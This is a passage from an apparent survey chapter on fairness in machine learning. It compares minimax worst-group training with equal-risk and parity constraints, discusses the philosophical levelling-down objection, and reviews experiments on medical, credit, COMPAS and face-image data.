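In a test that predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone, the possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. The new criterion achieved 57% for both groups.

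The new criterion guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, but here non-white workers did worse under it than under minimax regret. If the possible gain for white workers is 1 unit of squared error, the possible gain for non-white workers is about 10. Moving from minimax regret to relative improvement lowers the average error of white workers by about 1.3 units and raises that of non-white workers by about 2.5. The groups can therefore give up different amounts of their possible gain even when the percentages are equal.

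### When ordinary training is already minimax

Minimax training helps only if the groups must share a model and no single model is best for all of them. Suppose the lender can use a different classifier for each group. Using Classifier 1 for Group A and Classifier 3 for Group B gives risks of 10% and 15%, and an overall risk of 11%. No other combination is better for either group, so ordinary training and minimax training both lead to this one.

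Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove this in general under two conditions:

- The features reveal each person's group, and a function in the family F can identify it.
- The family is rich enough to combine any two of its classifiers by using one for the members of a group and the other for everyone else.

Ordinary training then gives every group the lowest training risk that any classifier in the family can achieve for that group. If some group could have a lower risk, the developer could replace the classifier for that group alone. The new classifier would still belong to the family and would have a lower overall risk, so the original could not have minimised overall risk.

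Decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition, because a tree can split on group first and then fit each branch separately. Ordinary logistic regression does not, even with group as a feature, because it can add a constant to one group's scores but must give income and debts the same weights for both groups. When the features reveal the group for only some members, the theorem still guarantees the best possible risk for those members, provided the family can identify them without including anyone from another group.

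Singh and colleagues also prove a version that does not require the features to reveal the group. Ordinary training again achieves the minimax risk if the label is independent of group among people with the same features, and if training finds the best prediction for every set of features. The weights in the formula of Martinez and colleagues drop out in the same two situations, when the features reveal the group and when the label is independent of group given the features.

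The tests covered 36 datasets and five kinds of model, with group included as a feature and MinimaxFair as the minimax method. On test data, ordinary training was on average no more than one percentage point less accurate than minimax training in the worst-off group for any of the five kinds, including logistic regression. For log loss, the tests could not rule out that ordinary training was worse by 0.01 with logistic regression or with eight-level decision trees. With two-level trees, the tests could no longer rule out a one-point difference in accuracy, as expected for a less flexible family of models.

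The tests did not generally show that the two methods perform equally well. Minimax training sometimes did much worse, particularly with neural networks, for which its guarantee does not hold. The statistical tests also treat the 36 datasets as separate evidence, although 24 of them are variations on only three census tasks, each combined with four states and two ways of grouping people.

The theorem covers risk on the training data but not sampling error, so a flexible model may still predict badly for a small group on new data. It is also least relevant to a lender who must use a short scorecard or cannot infer the applicant's group from the features. Minimax training is more useful in those cases, provided that applicants with the same features but from different groups repay at different rates.

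## The case for worst-group risk over equal risk, and the replies

When groups must share a model that cannot be the best one for all of them, a developer can either require equal group risks or make the largest group risk as small as possible. The argument for minimising the largest risk has four premises:

- The labels are trustworthy, so a group's measured risk shows how often the classifier is really wrong about its members.
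- Group risks are comparable, so a risk of 20% is equally bad in any group.
- What matters is how well the classifier serves each group, and the difference between groups has no importance of its own.
- For any classifier with equal group risks, the minimax classifier is at least as good for every group.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has no reason to require equal risks. The last is a theorem, but people can reasonably reject the other three.

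### The dominance argument

Suppose classifier e has the same risk r in every group, and m is the minimax classifier from the same family.

1. The largest group risk under m is at most r, because no classifier in the family, including e, has a smaller largest risk than m.
2. Every group's risk under m is at most that largest risk, so it is at most r, which is the same group's risk under e.

Martinez and colleagues proved this. It follows, as Diana and colleagues point out, that if m is strictly better than e for some group, the developer can equalise the risks only by deliberately adding errors.

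The proof also gives a method for finding the best equal-risk classifier: train the minimax classifier, then add errors in every group whose risk is below the largest. If the risks are 14% in Group A and 20% in Group B, reversing a random one in twelve of the decisions about Group A raises its risk to 20%. Martinez and colleagues prove that no equal-risk classifier in the family has a lower risk for any group than the result. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether to add the errors. Diana and colleagues give predicting which children are at risk of abuse as an example where adding errors would be hard to defend. Most of the families involved may be disadvantaged, so adding errors for one group would not redistribute from rich families to poor ones.

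The theorem covers only exact equality of risk. If a parity constraint allows some tolerance, the better-off group can do worse under minimax training than under the constraint. Among the lender's three classifiers in the previous section, Classifier 2 had a risk of 14% for Group A and 20% for the other group, while the minimax mixture had a risk of 18.1% for both. A parity constraint with a tolerance of 6 points permits Classifier 2, which is 4.1 points better for Group A. In general, if the constraint allows groups' risks to differ by at most t, a group's risk under the minimax classifier can exceed its risk under the constrained one by at most t.

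The theorem also doesn't apply to equal selection rates. Requiring them may give Group B more loans than minimax training does, and the proof doesn't refute the view that those loans matter more than the number of wrong predictions.

### When the two aims choose the same classifier

Martinez and colleagues state that, with two groups, minimising the gap is equivalent to minimising the larger risk if the developer considers only efficient classifiers. This is true when the efficient boundary is connected, meaning it has no breaks. Each move along the boundary lowers one group's risk and raises the other's. If the two risks are equal at some point, the gap there is zero, and a move in either direction would increase the larger risk. If Group B has the higher risk at every point, the gap and the larger risk are both smallest at the end of the boundary where Group B's risk is lowest.

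Equalising risk and minimising the worst group's risk can lead to different choices when only a few classifiers are available. Suppose the first of two classifiers has risks of 0.30 and 0.10 in the two groups, and the second has risks of 0.20 and 0.31. Both are efficient. The second has the smaller gap, 0.11 against 0.20, but the first has the smaller worst risk, 0.30 against 0.31. If a lender randomly uses the first classifier for about 35% of decisions and the second for the rest, the risk is about 0.235 in both groups, which is the best mixture by either standard.

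With three groups, randomising may not help:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Largest gap | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Second classifier | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Moving to the second classifier narrows the gap but raises the worst risk. The gap narrows mainly because Group 1's risk rises by 12 points, and the worst-off group's risk also rises by 4. Both classifiers can be efficient, because the move lowers Group 3's risk by 3 points. Every mixture of the two lies between them on both measures, so mixing them does not remove the conflict between the two aims.

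Requiring only equal risks does not rule out inefficient classifiers, and there may be no efficient classifier with equal risks. Fallah and colleagues consider this possibility for a linear regression that two groups share. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, Group A's risk is lowest at 0 and Group B's at 2, and each group's excess risk is the squared distance from its best value. Suppose Group A's risk cannot fall below 1 because its outcomes are noisy. The table shows the results when Group B's outcomes are somewhat noisier and when they are much noisier.

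| Lowest possible risk in B | Minimax choice | Risks in A and B | Equal-risk choice | Risks in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 and 3.25 | 1.5 | 3.25 and 3.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 and 7 | 2.5 | 7.25 and 7.25 |

In the second row, requiring equal risks makes the model worse for both groups. Fallah and colleagues show that the equal-risk model lies between the two groups' best models when the difference in noise is not too large, so this problem cannot arise when the noise is equal. Their fairness-accuracy frontier still includes the choice of 2.5, because they count a smaller gap as an advantage in itself. Only someone who values equality for its own sake would choose that model.

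### Levelling down as an objection to parity

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that parity constraints in general encourage levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. The developer first reclassifies some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with the least certain cases. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developer can still satisfy equal opportunity by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. This closes the gap without helping any Black patients, and doctors miss more cancers as a result.

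Training for accuracy under a parity constraint can lower the higher rate as well as raise the lower one. The constraint requires equal rates but doesn't set their level, so training settles on the level that loses the least accuracy. Both groups have uncertain decisions, and changing those reduces accuracy least. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions that are less uncertain.

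The earlier example of optimal thresholds shows how small the gain in accuracy can be. The most accurate rule with no gap lowers Group A's selection rate from 62.5% to 57.5% and is wrong 29.55% of the time. Keeping Group A's rate and raising Group B's to 62.5% also closes the gap, and is wrong 29.75% of the time. Per thousand applicants, the most accurate rule makes only two fewer mistakes than the alternative, but refuses 40 more people in Group A and 10 more in Group B.

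Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to have at least a stated selection rate or true positive rate. Lowering a group's rate then never helps satisfy the constraint. Like a cap on every group's risk, this approach requires someone to choose the level. They regard this as an advantage because they think people should discuss how much harm is acceptable in each application. But a minimum selection rate is useful only if a positive decision is good for the person who receives it.

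They accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. For example, when colleges cannot afford to fund women's sports at the level of the best-funded men's teams, some cuts to the men's budgets may be needed. They find this defence weak for classifiers, which do not usually distribute a fixed quantity. Hiring and university admissions often do have a fixed number of places, but a place refused to one group can then go to the other. Somebody gains from the refusal, so it is not levelling down.

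### Equality or priority for the worst-off

Philosophers had this dispute long before it arose over classifiers. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) argues that anyone who believes inequality is bad in itself must accept that removing it is an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. If half of a population is blind, blinding the other half would then be in one way a change for the better, although it would help nobody. Many people find this conclusion absurd, and Parfit calls the argument the Levelling Down Objection.

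The usual reply to the levelling-down objection is that equality is only one value among several. Someone who also cares about well-being can say that blinding the sighted would be much worse overall. Parfit anticipates this reply but thinks it misses the point, because the objection is that levelling down is not good in any way. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory can give the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

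As an alternative, Parfit describes the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This view often supports the same policies as a belief in equality, but for a different reason. Parfit draws an analogy with people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone badly off matters just as much when nobody is better off. On the Priority View, a loss to the better-off that helps no one is not good in any way.

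In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends the belief in equality by arguing that the levelling down objection gets its force from a more general principle, that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. This principle would rule out other values people hold. Many think it bad in itself if the wicked fare better than the good, even when nobody would gain from changing this. If the principle is false, inequality can be unfair, and in that respect bad, even when removing it would benefit nobody. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but would not blind anybody to bring it about.

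The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in theory. Temkin has no reason to want a lender to reverse one in twelve decisions about Group A just to match Group B's risk. A moderately weighted penalty on the gap fits his view better than a zero-tolerance constraint, which implies that no loss of well-being could outweigh equality.

The Priority View doesn't fully support minimax training either. Suppose one classifier has a risk of 5% for Group A and 30% for Group B, and another has a risk of 29% for both. Minimax training chooses the second, which raises Group A's risk by 24 points to lower Group B's by one. On the Priority View, a large enough benefit to the better-off can outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off. One way to express this is to minimise the sum of squared group risks. For equally large groups, that sum is 0.093 for the first classifier and 0.168 for the second,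 so the first is better.

The worst-off group may not be the one with the highest risk. Parfit mostly considers how well people's lives go as a whole, but a group's risk measures only how often one classifier is wrong about its members. On the Adult dataset, for example, minimax training gives priority to men. A moral theory that favours disadvantaged people supports minimax training only when the group with the highest risk is also disadvantaged, or when the errors do serious harm.

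### Is discrimination a comparative wrong?

Someone can reject the premise that only each group's own risk matters without believing that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose an employer interviews 20% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. The women's complaint is that the employer treats them worse than the men, and pointing out that their rate was lower last year would not answer it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that discrimination is essentially comparative. Parfit likewise distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns whether people are treated the same as others, from non-comparative justice, which concerns whether they get what they deserve.

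US courts have sometimes applied the comparative idea even when equality meant taking a benefit away. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that unequal treatment is itself an injury, and that withdrawing a benefit from the favoured group can remedy it. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), it upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools to Black and white residents alike after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

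Mittelstadt and colleagues use such cases to argue that equal treatment can leave the original wrong uncorrected. By closing its pools, the city told Black residents that it would rather have none than share them. This is a good argument against levelling down, but it also shows that people care about more than their own absolute position. A developer could send a similar message by using a minimax classifier that leaves a large gap, if collecting better data could have prevented the gap.

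Parfit describes a view that fits both intuitions. People who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have the others brought down. A supporter of minimax training can accept this view and treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly recommend parity measures for diagnosis and object only to using them to select the model.

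Deliberate levelling down can also put pressure on people who can remove the underlying cause. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly use a loss of performance for the favoured group to delay a model that serves another group badly, which would give the company a commercial reason to improve it. The argument works only if the loss is temporary and improvement is possible, so it doesn't justify permanently using a classifier with added errors.

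### Biased labels

Martinez and colleagues limit their method to problems where discrimination has not affected the labels. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a case where it had, in which medical triage systems used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness. If Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients, their recorded costs are lower. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have zero risk in both groups but would still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

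This failure affects equal-risk constraints as much as minimax training, because both use the same labels. It therefore gives no reason to prefer equal risk, though it can support a constraint on some other measure, such as selection rates or true positive rates.

In Blum and Stangl's setting, where the data omit many of a disadvantaged group's repayers, an equal opportunity constraint can stop the lender from refusing people whom the best rule would approve. Minimax training would refuse these people if their group had the highest recorded risk and the model could treat it separately, because refusing them gives the group its lowest recorded risk.

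### Groups whose outcomes are harder to predict

It is doubtful that the groups' risks are comparable when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose no rule can get Group A's risk below 5% or Group B's below 20%, and Group B makes up 20% of applicants. If the lender can achieve both minimums at once, the overall risk is 8%. Requiring equal risks raises it to at least 20%, because Group A's risk has to match Group B's. Than proves a general version of this trade-off for any non-negative loss. The trade-off holds for every possible decision rule, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

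Minimax training would leave Group A at 5% here, but it can also harm Group A when the groups must share a model. If Group B has the higher risk whatever the developer does, minimax training will raise Group A's risk by any amount if doing so lowers Group B's even slightly.

Minimax regret and relative improvement, from the previous section, both compare a group's risk with the lowest risk that any available model could achieve for it. In this invented example, a linear model predicts income from one feature, and the developer chooses the slope. Group A's best slope is 1, which gives it a squared error of 2, and Group B's best slope is 3, which gives it a squared error of 5. At any other slope, a group's error exceeds its minimum by the squared distance from its best slope. The baseline is a slope of zero, which predicts the average for everyone.

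| Criterion | Slope | Error in A | Error in B | Share of possible gain in A | Share of possible gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax risk, which also gives equal risk | 2.75 | 5.06 | 5.06 | −206% | 99% |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0% | 89% |
| Relative improvement | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 75% | 75% |

Minimising the worst risk leaves Group A with a much larger error than the baseline does, to serve Group B almost perfectly. Relative improvement avoids this but leaves Group B with more than three times Group A's error.

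Han and colleagues derive relative improvement from bargaining theory, in which the groups negotiate over a shared model and get the baseline if they fail to agree. For two groups, relative improvement is the only criterion that satisfies four axioms. The solution must be efficient and must treat the groups symmetrically. Adding better models to the options must not harm a group if the other group's best possible result stays the same. Finally, measuring one group's risk on a different scale must not change the solution. With more than two groups, no criterion satisfies all four, so Han and colleagues weaken the axiom about adding models.

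The axiom about scales is the contentious one. It makes sense if a unit of error means different things in different groups. But if the risk is the share of people whom a lender wrongly refuses, a point of risk is the same harm in either group, and ignoring the scale discards relevant information. Han and colleagues suggest that developers first decide which axioms suit the application and then use the criterion that follows. They do not claim that their own criterion is always best.

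Unequal predictability seems to be common. Han and colleagues compared how much two groups could gain in 400 tests on US income data, covering 50 states, two ways of dividing people into groups and four features. The gains were within about 25% of each other in 27% of the tests and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. But each test used only one feature, so the differences could be smaller in models that use many.

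A more serious objection to both regret and relative improvement is that they discount error from whatever makes a group hard to predict. The lowest achievable risk depends on the features and family of models the developer chose. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. If a lender relies on those scores, both measures treat part of the resulting error as unavoidable, although a different source of information might reduce it. Raw group risk still includes that error. Regret and relative improvement are easier to defend when the noise comes from the outcome itself and no reasonable amount of extra data would remove it.

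### Delayed harm from parity constraints

The arguments so far compare groups at the moment of decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to borrowers afterwards. In their model, a bank chooses a threshold for each group to maximise its profit. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If an applicant repays with probability q, the expected change in score after an approval is

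q × (gain from repaying) − (1 − q) × (loss from defaulting)

The effect on a group is the average of these changes over all its members, counting refused applicants as zero. Liu and colleagues call it active harm when the group's mean score falls, and relative harm when the mean is lower than it would have been without the constraint.

In this invented example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting removes 150, so a loan helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repaying, q, exceeds two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if q exceeds 80%. Values of q are spread evenly from 75% to 100% in Group A and from 0% to 100% in Group B. The table shows how demographic parity affects Group B at different shares of the applicant pool.

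| Bank's policy | Selection rate in B | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | +10.5 |
| Parity, B is half of applicants | 32% | +12.5 |
| Parity, B is 10% of applicants | 62% | +3.6 |
| Parity, B is 5% of applicants | 70% | −2.3 |

When Group B is small, the bank satisfies parity mainly by approving more Group B applicants, because lowering Group A's selection rate would lose more profit. At a selection rate of 70%, the bank lends to people in Group B who have only a 30% chance of repaying. When Group B is half of all applicants, parity helps Group B slightly, but the bank also cuts Group A's selection rate from 80% to 32%.

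Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each cause improvement, no change or decline. In some settings, demographic parity causes a decline but equal opportunity does not. Penalising the gap instead of constraining it gives qualitatively the same results. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. Without a parity constraint, the bank never causes a decline if every loan that is profitable for it also raises the borrower's expected score. The example meets this condition because the bank's threshold of 80% is above two thirds.

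The result also assumes that the credit score contains everything relevant to repayment, so that two people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group. If the bank instead underestimates Group B's ability to repay, it approves too few of its members without a constraint, and parity is less likely to push lending too far. Liu and colleagues find that this error narrows the range of cases in which parity causes a decline. The model also covers only one round of lending and gives no direct weight to what a refused applicant loses, such as the chance to start a business.

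None of this shows that minimax training would do better. Liu and colleagues studied constraints on selection rates and true positive rates, not on group risk, and low risk does not guarantee a good outcome for borrowers. With zero-one loss, risk in Group B is lowest when the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 50%, including people between 50% and 67%, whose scores would fall on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a reliable model of what happens after each decision could directly maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting lost profit.

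## Experiments that compare gap constraints with minimax training

The theorem that favours minimax training over equal risk does not show how large the difference is on real data. Few experiments compare minimax training directly with gap constraints, and their results range from enormous differences to almost none.

### Deaths in intensive care

Martinez and colleagues used clinical notes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They formed eight groups from age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome (survived or died). The smallest group contained 0.4% of the patients and the largest 57%. The table shows average test results over five random splits of the data.

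| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover | 89.3% | 25.1% | 76.4 |
| Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint | 86.2% | 32.0% | 62.9 |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax training | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then corrected towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

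The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was about 2 points for most methods and 5 for the prejudice remover, so chance does not explain the main differences. But the comparison is uneven because the covariance constraint is a surrogate for equal selection rates and is not designed to raise any group's accuracy.

Defining the groups by outcome matters even more. Among patients who died, accuracy is the true positive rate. Deaths are the rarer outcome, so an ordinary model can be right about most patients while missing most of the deaths. Minimax training corrects this by predicting death much more often, which lowers average accuracy by 13 points. Requiring equal selection rates could not have helped, because a model that predicts death equally often for patients who died and patients who survived cannot distinguish the two groups.

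The models also differed. Minimax training could adapt the whole network to its objective, whereas the rival methods trained linear classifiers on features the ordinary network had already learned, partly because the available software supported only linear models.

Balanced sampling, which simply shows the network each group equally often, achieved 89% of minimax training's improvement for the worst group. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving rare groups more weight. Searching for the best weights added the remaining 6 points.

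The corrected minimax model is a closer test of equal risk. The correction left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the unweighted average over the eight groups from 78.3% to 72.3%, which is levelling down. A gap of 11 points remained on the test data. A hospital could not use this correction, because it requires knowing each patient's group, and the groups are defined partly by whether the patient will die.

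Martinez and colleagues also classified about 10,000 images of skin lesions. They used the seven diagnoses as groups because the ordinary model showed no significant discrimination by age or race. For the worst-predicted diagnosis, the Brier score (a squared error for predicted probabilities) was 1.38 with ordinary training, 0.64 with balanced sampling and 0.56 with minimax training. Because the groups were diagnoses, these results are useful evidence about rare diseases but not about discrimination.

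### Income and credit

The differences nearly disappear when the groups are demographic. On the Adult dataset, where men have the higher risk, Martinez and colleagues found these accuracies for men:

| Method | Accuracy for men | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 80.5% | 0.4 points |
| Covariance constraint | 80.9% | 0.3 |
| Prejudice remover | 80.9% | 0.4 |
| Minimax logistic regression | 81.0% | 0.4 |
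| Minimax neural network | 81.3% | 0.3 |

With four groups formed from sex and ethnicity, worst-group accuracy was between 80.0% and 81.0% for every method. The covariance constraint also left average accuracy at 84.7%, the same as with ordinary training. Methods that close the gap in selection rates on Adult usually lose some accuracy, so this constraint was probably too loose to have much effect.

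On the German credit data, accuracy for women ranged from 68.8% to 73.5%, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 8.6 points, so these results are too noisy to rank the methods.

### Equal errors on COMPAS and bicycle rentals

Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with an algorithm that requires equal group errors. They used 4,904 COMPAS records with nine features, and defined protected groups by race and by sex at the same time. Both algorithms used paired regression, so neither had an advantage from its model type.

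Under minimax training, the highest group error was about 32.5% and the lowest about 29.5%. Under the equal-error constraint, every group's error was between 38% and 39%. The constraint therefore raised the error for every group, even those it might have been expected to help. For comparison, a classifier that never predicts re-arrest is wrong for about 44% of these people.

Diana and colleagues say that the only way to equalise the errors was a model that did worse on every group. Yet their own argument for minimax training describes a way that raises error less, by adding errors to the better-off groups until all groups are at 32.5%. The further six points of error in their equal-error model must come from the restriction to linear rules or from the training algorithm, which is only a heuristic for classification. The result is a reason for caution about equal-error algorithms in practice,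 but it overstates how much equality itself raises error. The reported errors are also from the training data, with no measure of spread across runs.

The bicycle test avoids the problem with heuristics because it uses exact linear regression. The data cover 8,760 hours of rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from minimax to equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and changed nothing else. This is a pure case of levelling down, although the groups are seasons rather than people with a claim to fair treatment.

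Minimax training can also bring group errors close to equal without a constraint. In a regression on the Communities and Crime dataset, it nearly equalised the errors of three groups of communities, while communities where white residents were the largest group had slightly lower error. Diana and colleagues expect this pattern because a minimax solution usually has at least two groups tied for the highest error.

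### Levelling down in image classifiers

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, measured how several fairness methods changed each group's accuracy. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, in the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. They compared each method with an ordinary network of the same design. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the 13 attributes.

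| Method | Gap in true positive rate, before and after | True positive rate, worse-off group | True positive rate, better-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group | Accuracy, better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 15.2 to 7.7 | +2.7 | −4.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Separate classifier for each sex | 15.2 to 9.6 | +9.0 | +3.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Adversary | 15.2 to 18.9 | −16.4 | −12.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
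| Penalty on the squared gap | 12.5 to 3.8 | −9.0 | −17.8 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| FairMixup, another gap penalty | 8.0 to 3.6 | −28.7 | −33.0 | −5.1 | −3.4 |

The two gap penalties produced the smallest gaps, but by making the networks miss more positive cases in both groups. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, where only the better-off group is harmed.

Zietlow and colleagues conclude that the better-off group suffers the larger loss, but with the gap penalties this holds only for true positive rates, not for accuracy. The squared penalty lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for the worse-off group and by almost nothing for the better-off group, so the accuracy gap widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points. Reweighting and separate classifiers, however, raised the worse-off group's true positive rate, so a method that lowers accuracy can still improve the measure it targets.

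To explain the losses, Zietlow and colleagues divide each group's error into label noise, bias (the systematic error of this type of model) and variance (the error that depends on which training examples the model happened to see). A large network fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so the first two terms are close to zero and

gap on new data ≈ |variance in Group A − variance in Group B|

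When a network makes almost no errors on its training photographs, a constraint on those errors has almost nothing to correct. Minimax training on the same photographs has the same weakness, as Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO. A penalty can still reduce the gap on new data by making the network less accurate, since a network that guesses at random has no gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that parity constraints encourage levelling down, except when model selection fails or the model is not expressive enough to treat the groups differently. The second exception does not apply to large image networks, which are expressive enough.

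Zietlow and colleagues' own method generates extra training photographs by blending several real faces that share an attribute. One version finds the worst-off group on held-out data after each step and adds photographs for that group, which makes it a minimax method. With men and women as the groups, this version raised worst-group accuracy from 90.14% to 90.36%, and adding photographs without targeting any group raised it to 90.35%. Targeting mattered only when the groups were defined by both sex and the correct answer. For those groups, in a test on 32 attributes with the full training set, targeted photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while untargeted photographs raised it only to 61.8%. Targeted photographs also reduced the gap in true positive rates from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

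Zietlow and colleagues reported each method's results from the stage of training where its worst-group accuracy on the evaluation data was highest. This makes all the worst-group figures somewhat optimistic, and the gap penalties might have produced smaller gaps at another stage.

### One network with two objectives

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, made the cleanest comparison by changing only the objective. They trained a single network on CelebA to recognise 26 attributes and to infer the person's sex. They then chose a decision threshold for each inferred sex on validation data, in two ways:

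- The gap version maximised accuracy while limiting the gap in true positive rates to 1 point.
- The minimax version maximised the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and correct answer.

The results on test data were:

| Attributes | Version | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any combination | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 independent of gender | Ordinary | 93.1% | 64.1% | 16.5 points |
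| | Gap | 92.8% | 72.3% | 3.2 |
| | Minimax | 90.9% | 85.8% | 3.5 |
| 6 dependent on gender | Ordinary | 86.7% | 43.4% | 26.4 |
| | Gap | 85.8% | 52.5% | 3.9 |
| | Minimax | 82.3% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| 6 inconsistently labelled | Ordinary | 83.0% | 36.1% | 21.9 |
| | Gap | 82.1% | 44.3% | 2.4 |
| | Minimax | 79.2% | 69.5% | 4.9 |

The minimax version reduced the gap almost as much as the gap version did, although its objective has no gap term. The four combinations give a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each sex. Raising the lowest of these four rates also raises a true positive rate that is far below the other, so the gap tends to shrink. The minimax version's average accuracy was 2 to 3.5 points lower than the gap version's.

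The gap version raised the lowest accuracy by 8 or 9 points, so it did not level down on this measure. Another table by Delaney and colleagues, covering 32 attributes, shows a fall from 61.7% to 54.2%, but this is weak evidence of levelling down because the table probably mixes two different networks. The 61.7% is identical to the figure for Zietlow and colleagues' ordinary network, while the average accuracy beside it is 90.5% instead of 87.4%.

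Delaney and colleagues also tested boosted decision trees on Adult, again with groups that combined sex and the correct answer. Minimax training raised the lowest group accuracy on test data from 59.6% to 77.9%. Choosing thresholds on validation data for a similar objective raised it to 80.5%, with slightly higher overall accuracy (84.6% against 84.1%). Minimax training had reached 85.2% on its training data, so it had overfitted.

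Martinez and colleagues found differences of about a point on the same dataset when the groups were simply men and women. Delaney and colleagues go further, saying that for flexible models, minimax and ordinary training are indistinguishable unless the groups include the label. This fits the theorem on when the two coincide. The large advantages of minimax training in these experiments therefore mostly concern people with a rare outcome within each demographic group.

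Minimum rates, which Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to parity, also did well on CelebA. When both sexes had to have a true positive rate of at least 90%, separate thresholds for each sex achieved an average accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary network with a single adjustment for everyone.

### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) tests BADR, a two-level method that uses a chosen unfairness measure to select among efficient models. It compares BADR with minimax training, balanced sampling, ordinary sampling and fitting one group alone, using six measures of unfairness that include gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and equalized odds. BADR and minimax training both had consistently low unfairness, and both beat ordinary sampling and one-group fitting on all six measures. This agrees with the CelebA result that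 minimax training can shrink gaps it does not target.

However, the results varied widely between runs. Over 102 classification runs, minimax training had an average test accuracy of 76.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Over 40 regression runs, its average error was 2.5, with a standard deviation of 4.1. With this much variation, the averages alone may not show which method usually does better on the same run.

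*A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) tests a loss-reweighting method on COMPAS with two groups. It reports that the method had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, slightly worse worst-group accuracy than minimax training, and higher average test accuracy than both. Because ordinary training is meant to maximise average accuracy, the gain over it may be a real improvement or a sign that the ordinary model was poorly tuned.

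*Advancing Equal Opportunity Fairness and Group Robustness through Group-Level Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning* (Sulaiman, Mahmoud and Roy, 2025) uses constraints that could both narrow gaps between groups and improve results for the worst-off group. The method requires the network to score every positive case above every negative case by a fixed margin, both within each group and overall, and uses Lagrange multipliers to penalise violations. They report smaller gaps in true positive rates and better worst-group accuracy on two sets of face photographs and one of online comments, without a loss of overall accuracy. The constraints resemble minimum standards more than parity constraints in that they never compare one group's rate with another's, so a model cannot satisfy them by making predictions worse for the better-off group.

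### How the design of a test affects the winner

Each method should perform best on the measure it optimises. If training worked perfectly, the minimax classifier would by definition have the lowest worst-group risk on the training data, and no classifier within the gap tolerance would be more accurate on that data than the constrained one. Such results mainly confirm that the algorithm worked. Results on new data, or on a measure that neither method optimised, are more informative.

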